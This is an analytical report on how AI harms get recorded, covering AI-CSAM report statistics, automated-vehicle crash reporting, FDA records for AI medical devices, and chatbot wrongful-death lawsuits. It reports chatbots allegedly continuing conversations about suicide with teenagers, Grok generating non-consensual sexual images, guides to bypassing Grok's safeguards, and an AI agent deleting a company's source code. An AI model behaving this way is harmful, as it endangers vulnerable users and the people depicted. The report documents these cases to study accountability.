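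The confusion began with the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI", according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Companies ticked it for newly generated images, for text prompts requesting them, for known images that users uploaded to a chatbot, and for known images in training data. They could specify which they meant in an optional free-text field. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their digital fingerprints.

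In July 2025, the New York Times reported a total of 485,000 reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports as part of its attempt to keep abuse images out of its models, but this explanation became public only in January 2026. Until then, for about six months, lawmakers took the reports as evidence that models were producing such images.

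NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) has since broken down the 2025 reports, apart from Amazon's:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering existing abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to say how | over 133,000 |
| Users attempting to generate material from uploaded images and prompts | over 30,000 |
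| Abuse material in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | about 3,000 |

Reports of users who generated or possessed AI-made material, the category closest to what most readers imagine, make up about half a percent of the headline total. NCMEC's summary counts 182,000 reports about offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That figure appears to combine three rows, and four-fifths of it consists of alterations to existing files.

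Reports still rose sharply when Amazon's are excluded. The remaining reports number between 330,000 (the sum of the categories) and 400,000 (the difference between the two rounded totals), which is five to six times the 67,000 filed in 2024. But this comparison excludes Amazon from only one of the two years. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it ticked the AI box on all of them, other companies filed only about 36,000 that year, and their reports grew nine- to elevenfold.

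Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material therefore looks too strong for 2025 as a whole. Companies other than Amazon filed about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 and more than twice as many in the second. The reason for this growth is unclear. Offenders may have used AI more, companies may have started scanning more, or staff may have marked reports as AI-related more readily.

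A change in the law can produce the same kind of jump. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online companies to report child sex trafficking. Their reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase NCMEC attributes to the new requirement. Counts made by NCMEC's staff are more reliable evidence, although they also depend on what companies submit. Since 2023, staff have classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material, and more than 275 victims of such material have been identified.

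### Harms and causes that drop out

A chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine may cause serious harm without saying anything unlawful. Content law then produces no record of the exchange, because there is no item to remove and no offence to report. Families who blame a chatbot for a suicide have mostly turned to product liability law instead. The Online Safety Act also applies least to private conversations, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

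Records omit the cause of a failure even more often. A CyberTipline report on a Grok image would identify a user and a file, which fits the theory that the user was to blame. xAI has adopted that theory in court. In July it sued a 67-year-old man whom it accuses of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). The states argue that xAI designed the product badly, and their evidence comes from documents other than content reports. Their complaints quote safety instructions telling Grok to presume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" means a minor. Other information about xAI's role also came from outside content reports. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Securities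 law produced another record, SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

One could reply that content law exists to stop harm, not to explain it. A woman whose altered photograph is circulating needs it removed more than she needs an engineer's account of how Grok made it. By that measure the law does fairly well. NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the material came down in 2.6 days on average. In practice the law also reaches much further than an American statute does on paper. Uploads from outside the United States accounted for 77% of the year's reports, and NCMEC has partners in 170 countries and territories. Governments can also act against a whole service. Indonesia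 and Malaysia had banned Grok by the time Ofcom opened its case, according to ICT Business' *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok*. X introduced its main restrictions two days after the case opened, long before any regulator had established what went wrong.

That is a good argument for keeping removal powers, but removal works less well against an image generator than against a photograph. NCMEC shares the fingerprints of 12.1 million known files with 78 companies so they can detect copies automatically. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list until someone finds, reports and checks it, and by then the same model may have made thousands more. Clubic reports that in June, five months after the restrictions, WIRED still found dozens of non-consensual sexual images on Grok's website, and that guides to bypassing the safeguards were circulating openly.

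## Failures treated as defects in vehicles and medical devices

Product safety law covers AI failures in products that companies sell or operate, such as a car that steers itself or software that reads medical scans. Regulators look for defects, so they ask on their forms which product was involved, a detail that breach notifications and removal decisions can leave out. The two most developed official datasets are both American. One covers crashes of vehicles with automated driving features, and the other covers injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices.

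### Which crashes companies must report

Until 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, relied largely on quarterly "early warning" reports from manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), these reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving, and they included a death only if someone had already alleged a defect. In June 2021 the agency issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies, currently 106, to report crashes directly.

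The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact, so a company can't avoid reporting it on the grounds that the software handed back control at the last moment. A crash can also count if the vehicle hit nothing but allegedly contributed, for example by braking abruptly before two other cars collided.

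NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these triggers and deadlines:

| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
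| Less damage, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

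Since the 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June of that year, companies have had five days instead of one to report a death, a hospital case or a struck pedestrian, and they no longer have to report every automated driving crash, however slight. NHTSA extended the deadline because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often started several days later. The amendment also ended the reporting of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and most duplicate reports from different companies. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that the cars had become safer.

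By August 2026 the files held 3,336 separate reports on automated driving systems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 2,668 distinct crashes after removing duplicates, parking lot crashes and cases where the system was not confirmed as engaged. An NHTSA analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), counted 1,493 up to June 2025. The two may have cleaned the data differently, but the gap suggests that over 40% of the crashes happened in the last 14 months, under the narrower rules. For Level 2 systems, Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 crashes and about 85% of the industry's reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026).

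NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) forecasts 9,574 filings a year, including updates, of which 5,425 would be initial reports on automated driving. The latter figure, a planning number used to estimate paperwork, is higher than the total number of automated driving reports in the first five years. The notice also proposes keeping the order unchanged for three more years and mentions a plan to make it a permanent regulation.

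### What the public cannot read

NHTSA gets the whole report, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields from the public as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The agency wants these requests to be narrow, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a properly filed request keeps the information confidential until the agency's chief counsel rules on it.

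An outsider would most need these three fields to tell a software fault from bad luck. Lambert found that Tesla had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Lambert and colleagues at the news site Electrek have been using the remaining fields (city, month, vehicle, road, speed and time) to match Tesla's reports to fatal crashes that local media covered as ordinary accidents. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the latest matches. In these cases the press and the regulator each had part of the record, and the public could not tell from either part alone that a driver assistance system had been on.

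Electrek reported that Tesla also withheld every crash narrative for its robotaxis until May 2026, when it released all 17. Most of the crashes were apparently not the software's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote human operator was driving in two of them. In one, the safety monitor on board asked for help, and the operator took over, sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. Before the release, anyone counting Tesla's reports as failures of automated driving would have included both crashes, which made the software look worse.

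The product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from releasing information that companies have claimed as confidential business information, and that it would keep reviewing those claims.

### The Cruise report

Redaction keeps facts from the public, but a company can also leave them out of its report, as Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did in 2023. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the event as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

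Cruise staff knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. The report the company filed with NHTSA that day described the collision but omitted the dragging, and so did its ten-day update. The dragging made this an AI failure. A human driver had caused the first impact, and a careful person driving the Cruise car might also have struck the woman, but probably wouldn't have dragged her.

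The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that company leaders had been preoccupied with correcting press stories that blamed Cruise's car for the crash. They had also planned to show regulators the full video instead of describing it, but poor internet connections disrupted some of the showings. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

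In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deferred prosecution agreement, for filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The penalties show that the order can be enforced to some extent, but they depended on video evidence. A less serious omission, in a crash that no other agency was examining, would be much harder to catch.

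Less dramatic gaps are common. Jang used a language model to classify whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police, based only on the narrative, then compared the results with the tick-box fields in the same reports. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classed the crash as not reportable and the narrative never mentioned the police. The same happened in 20 of 112 crashes with an air bag deployment. The companies hadn't hidden those facts, since they appeared elsewhere on the form, but the wording of a narrative still affects what readers conclude. Of 26 crashes where the damage showed that the automated vehicle had done the striking, the model classified only seven that way from the operator's account.

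### Why crash counts cannot rank safety

Companies can report only the crashes they know about, and some have much better data than others. Some cars transmit data automatically after a crash, while others transmit little. Because most Level 2 cars are privately owned, the maker of a car that transmits little may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts it and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a maker with better data may therefore report more crashes than a maker whose cars crash just as often. Tesla's 85% share probably reflects both its better data and the large number of miles its customers drive with the systems engaged.

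Ford, by contrast, collected data from its cars to evaluate its BlueCruise system but had not designed that programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports, citing federal crash investigators, describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when the investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports wants makers to be required to identify crashes whenever they are technically able to. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already includes information from any source. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a maker that chooses not to collect crash data still ends up with a shorter list of crashes.

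Automatic data doesn't guarantee prompt reports either. In September 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla. The agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 reports that may have come late, some of them several months or more after the crash. Because reports can arrive this late, any count for a recent month is provisional. The agency also asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints and warranty claims but that Tesla may never have reported.

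Distance matters as much as detection. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers a service that began with about a dozen cars. Waymo reported 648 crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, but its cars drove roughly 116 million miles there, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Ranking the two by crashes would put Tesla far ahead simply because it was small. Dividing Waymo's crashes by the paper's mileage estimates also changes the order of Waymo's own cities, moving Austin from last place to first:

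| Area | Reported crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Austin has the fewest crashes but the highest crash rate per mile. The comparison of rates is also uncertain, because each city's mileage is estimated from its share of Waymo's past total. If Austin's service grew faster than the others, its true mileage was higher than estimated and its crash rate lower. Differences in traffic could explain much of the remaining gap between cities.

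The order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA declined to add that requirement in 2026, saying that the order is an early warning system and was not designed for scorecards. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between watching for incidents and comparing systems. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, complains that the data lack context and cannot support valid statistical comparisons. The association has an interest in lighter reporting requirements, but NHTSA agrees with it on this point.

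Good studies of crash rates exist for operators that publish their mileage. Jang cites one in which driverless Waymo cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But companies choose whether to publish their mileage, and those with poor rates have little reason to. Jang avoids this problem by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage. In serious rear-end collisions, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers strike and are struck equally often. This comparison shows which types of crash are more or less typical of automated vehicles, but not whether they crash less overall.

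A reporting trigger can also measure something other than harm. Jang found 791 crashes in which tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle, against 159 in which they removed the other vehicle, although the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one that got hit. This is probably because fleet operators send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged.

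### Driving failures without a crash

A self-driving car that blocks an ambulance may cause a death without hitting anything, and in that case the order does not require a report. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The crash files could show that pattern only if the cars had also hit something.

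NHTSA can investigate such behaviour, but it has to learn about it some other way. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened in October, NHTSA is considering a petition about Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis. It lists one complaint and three social media videos as evidence, with no crashes and no reports from the manufacturer, although Tesla presumably has speed records for each car.

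Commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect near misses, and it refused because of the burden. That burden would be real, since a fleet driving millions of miles a week brakes hard very often and somebody would have to decide which events count. A rule limited to cases where a vehicle blocks an emergency vehicle or illegally passes a school bus would be easier to apply.

### How medical device reports work

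The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. It has also long collected reports of one kind of near miss, malfunctions that harmed nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm.

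Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries within the same period, normally to the manufacturer alone. They don't have to report malfunctions. Individual doctors and patients may submit reports but don't have to. The FDA receives over two million reports a year on devices of every kind and publishes them, with redactions, in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA warns users not to calculate rates from these reports, for much the same reasons as NHTSA.

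The three categories of death, injury and malfunction suit a pump that stops or a wire that breaks better than they suit statistical software. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 90% of tumours on scans, the software may miss one and still be performing as specified, so the miss may not be a malfunction. It could still count as a serious injury, but somebody would have to discover the tumour, perhaps a year later, go back to the scan and attribute the delayed diagnosis to the software instead of the radiologist who also looked at it.

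Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, scanners or clinical habits change, so no particular date prompts a report. Bias is even harder to report. If software misses disease more often in darker skin, each miss looks like an ordinary error. Only a comparison across many patients reveals the difference, so even an accurate report about one patient cannot show it.

### What researchers have found in the device records

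*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on AI devices. The 823 devices it covers, which the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, had 943 reports in total. Most reports were about malfunctions, and nearly all came from a handful of products. The paper concludes that the reporting system is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices, partly because its categories do not capture problems such as drift.

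Roughly one report per device over 14 years could mean that the devices are very safe, or that users don't recognise failures or don't report them. The database doesn't show which explanation is right. The reports also don't reliably show whether the AI or the hardware around it was at fault.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received fewer than ten reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, before its manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports were unconfirmed, and TruDi's current owner said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injuries. Wider use or greater attention could explain part of the rise. Determining whether the AI contributed would require the number of operations and an engineering analysis of each event, but MAUDE reports do not have to include either.

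Reports of deaths are sometimes filed under the wrong category. Lalani and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) searched the narratives of reports on all kinds of devices from 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died". They estimated that 23% of the reports involving a death, about 31,500, were filed as injuries, malfunctions or something else. The person filing chooses the category, which matters because the FDA routinely reviews every report labelled as a death but not every report in the other categories. Nobody has shown that the proportion is the same for AI devices. But when software contributes to a death by delaying a diagnosis, the person filing has more reason to doubt the device's role than when an implant fails.

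Recalls describe a fault in a product rather than one patient's experience. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function led to another 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

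Wrong results, which the adverse event categories handle poorly, were the main reason for recalls. Companies evidently find some of these errors through their own testing or customers' complaints, even without an injury report. But a device is recalled only if someone finds a fault, so the lack of a recall doesn't prove that the other 890 devices are safe. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for over 90% of the recalls. They may have sold more units or faced more pressure from investors to launch early, as the paper suggests, but they may also have monitored their products better.

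### Software that is not a medical device

All of these duties depend on the software being a medical device, which turns largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. An app sold to detect depression is probably a device, while a general chatbot that users ask about their depression may not be. If both give the same dangerous advice, only the first manufacturer has to consider a report to the FDA, although the families of users may be able to sue either company. (The EU draws its own boundary, and its AI Act leaves most incidents involving medical devices to device law.)

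The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the US definition of a medical device, including software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also excluded decision support for health professionals, provided that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The rationale for excluding decision support is that a doctor who can check the advice will catch the mistakes, but this is less convincing when the doctor is busy and the tool is usually right.

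In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, further narrowing the range of products to which it applies device rules. It will not enforce those rules against decision-support software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its 2022 guidance had expected such software to present several options. The FDA will also treat some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin as general wellness products, if the maker offers the readings for wellness purposes only. It also doesn't intend to enforce the reporting rules for low-risk wellness products.

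Six months earlier, in July 2025, the FDA had warned the fitness company WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Under the new policy, a wristband that shows a normal reading to a user with dangerously high blood pressure may generate no adverse event report. If the same error occurred in a device sold for managing hypertension, its manufacturer would have to report it if it could lead to serious harm. The change spares small companies a good deal of paperwork for products that are mostly harmless, but it also removes the reports from which the FDA might learn that one of them is harmful.

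Hospitals have already used a prediction tool of this kind without FDA clearance. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It failed to flag 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Epic disputed the findings. In 2022 the FDA said that software predicting sepsis should generally count as a device, and in 2024 it authorised a competing sepsis tool, whose manufacturer must report serious failures. The evidence on Epic's model came instead from a university hospital that had the patient records and chose to test the model.

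## Chatbot harms treated as product liability claims

When a general-purpose chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, the reporting duties for personal data breaches, unlawful content and medical devices usually don't apply. The user's family can still sue, and since 2024 a growing number of American families have done so, arguing that the chatbot is a defective product.

Product liability law imposes no general duty to report each harm, so a record begins only when somebody brings a claim. The claimant can then demand the company's internal documents. Under strict liability, the claimant must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Strict liability generally covers products and not services, which gives companies good reason to argue that a chatbot is a service.

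### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

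Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. American courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, so she separated what the characters said from how the company had built the app. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She had also objected to the app's design, because it didn't confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from design defects of this kind. She cited a Florida case in which the court had treated Lyft's app as a product because the app's alleged fault was distracting a driver, who hit someone. On the First Amendment, she said only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

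The ruling didn't establish why Sewell died, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true. It also doesn't bind other courts. But it gave lawyers a reason to describe chatbot deaths in terms of design choices that fit product law, such as missing age checks, because a complaint that focuses on the chatbot's words risks looking like an attack on speech. Court records of these deaths therefore tend to include design choices that content law leaves out, although lawyers select them with the legal test in mind.

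The case never reached trial, so no court has decided whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. None of the court documents disclosed the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The allegations still reached lawmakers, because Garcia (2025) cited filings from the case as exhibits in testimony to the US Senate.

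### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his devices, found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI that August. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's role would have remained hidden forever if they had not searched. This is plausible because no law required OpenAI to tell anyone, and an investigator may not think to read a chat history. Families don't always have the devices. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that security forces examined 15-year-old Mathias Habib's devices after he died in Lebanon in April 2026, and that his family says it went three months without information.

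The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message for signs of danger in real time. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age. The Raines also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI changed its written instructions for its models from refusing conversations about self-harm to continuing them, and that in February 2025 it removed the subject from its list of disallowed content.

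A breach notification or CyberTipline report wouldn't normally contain this much about how an AI system behaved and what its developer could have known. But these are allegations, and an automated score doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI saw the messages. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company filed the full transcripts under seal. There are good reasons to keep a dead teenager's conversations private, but the public has only the excerpts each side chose and can't check them against the full transcripts.

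In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought the Raine case together with similar ones. Focal News counted 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, which remains an open question. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) reported in July that the litigation could last for years and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more cases.

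That number is a poor measure of how often chatbots harm people. One event can lead to two lawsuits. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, one suit was brought in state court over the killing and another in federal court over the suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A harm leads to no lawsuit if no chat log survives or no relative is willing to sue. The total also depends on how many clients a few law firms take on. Tech Justice Law filed four new suits with its partners on a single day in October 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones.

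### Consumer safety reports and SB 243

In the United States, makers of consumer goods must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The statute defines a consumer product as an "article" made or distributed for consumers, and the CPSC has dealt with software mainly as a part of physical goods. McGregor writes that software has never faced this kind of scrutiny. This is one expert's view and not a ruling, but a chatbot company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report. Conway's decision doesn't change this, because she was applying Florida's liability law, so an app can be a product in a family's lawsuit without being covered by the federal reporting rule.

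This gap also affects what regulators learn from settlements. Under a separate CPSC rule, a manufacturer must report a product model if at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. If Character.AI were a consumer product, its developer's settlements could have counted towards that threshold.

Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required manufacturers to notify the authorities when a consumer product causes death or serious harm to health. Its recitals mention mental health, but its definition of a product refers to an "item" and does not expressly include software supplied on its own. It is therefore uncertain whether a chatbot maker must report a suicide under the regulation.

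California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies specifically to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, among others. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

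Under SB 243, operators will not have to report deaths, injuries or dangerous replies. If each of the 100 or more times ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help had counted as a crisis referral, OpenAI's annual total would have been higher by that number, but readers could not have told that those referrals all went to one boy or that he died. A chatbot that fails to recognise a crisis also makes no referral, so a low total could mean that few users were in distress or that the software was bad at noticing. The most informative records may again come from court, since the law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

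### The EU Product Liability Directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly makes it one, even when people use it over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A chatbot released before that date could come under the new rules if its maker later modifies it substantially, for instance through an update.

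Defendants can still dispute liability under the directive because its recitals say that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A chatbot company could argue that its software worked properly and that the harm came from the information in a reply, much as the defendants in the Garcia case argued that the chatbot's output was speech.

The directive also limits which harms lead to claims. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. For example, a man whom ChatGPT falsely calls a murderer could not claim under the directive for damage to his reputation alone, and a company whose AI agent deleted its source code could not claim at all.

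The rule on evidence matters most for the historical record. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The disclosure rule is a larger change for Europe than it would be for the United States, because many European legal systems give claimants little access to an opponent's files.

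Disclosing evidence to a claimant does not make it public. The directive does require member states to publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts, and the European Commission to collect them in a public database. That database could become an official record of defective AI products, but it will take years to fill and will omit every case that settles or ends in a lower court.

### How lawsuits reveal and conceal records

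In American cases most of the evidence comes from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, and this can happen quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. No incident reporting law would have given her his chat logs, but the judge ordered the company to give them to her lawyers within eight days of her filing, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

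Later in a case, expert witnesses may examine the logs and the system's design and report on what went wrong. Their reports are the closest thing in product liability to an accident investigation, although each side chooses and pays its own experts. Outsiders usually see expert reports and internal documents only if somebody files them publicly or uses them at trial, and until then a protective order often keeps them confidential.

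A settlement can stop the process before that point. *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Snap and TikTok agreed to settle with the plaintiff shortly before the first social media addiction trial began, Snap confidentially and TikTok on undisclosed terms. Meta and Google went to trial, and in March 2026 the jury found them liable. The public record on a company can therefore depend on whether it settles or goes to trial. Families also have reasons to settle, since a trial may take years and expose a child's private life.

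Legal privilege can keep documents out of discovery. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so OpenAI could not make a chat log privileged by sending it to a lawyer, but it might be able to protect an analysis of why the model behaved as it did.

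Companies sometimes claim attorney–client privilege over too much material. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge in the social media litigation ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney–client privilege.

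The best evidence of how privilege affects investigations comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with computer breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that after a breach, an outside lawyer often hires the technical investigators and controls their work. To protect privilege, lawyers frequently told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted their direct contact with the company, and limited who inside it could read their conclusions. Some lawyers told them not to write a report at all. Insurers, who could have compared breaches across many companies, often received no written findings.

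Lawyers had grounds for this caution. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its 2019 breach, partly because the company would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of litigation. Interviews are better evidence of how such practices arise than of how common they are. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI companies, but the incentives are much the same. A company that expects wrongful death suits has at least as much reason for caution as one that has lost customer data.

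### Bug reports and complaints

McGregor observes that many companies already collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These serve some of the purposes of incident records without requiring the company to describe anything as a harm. They also cover far more events than lawsuits do. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

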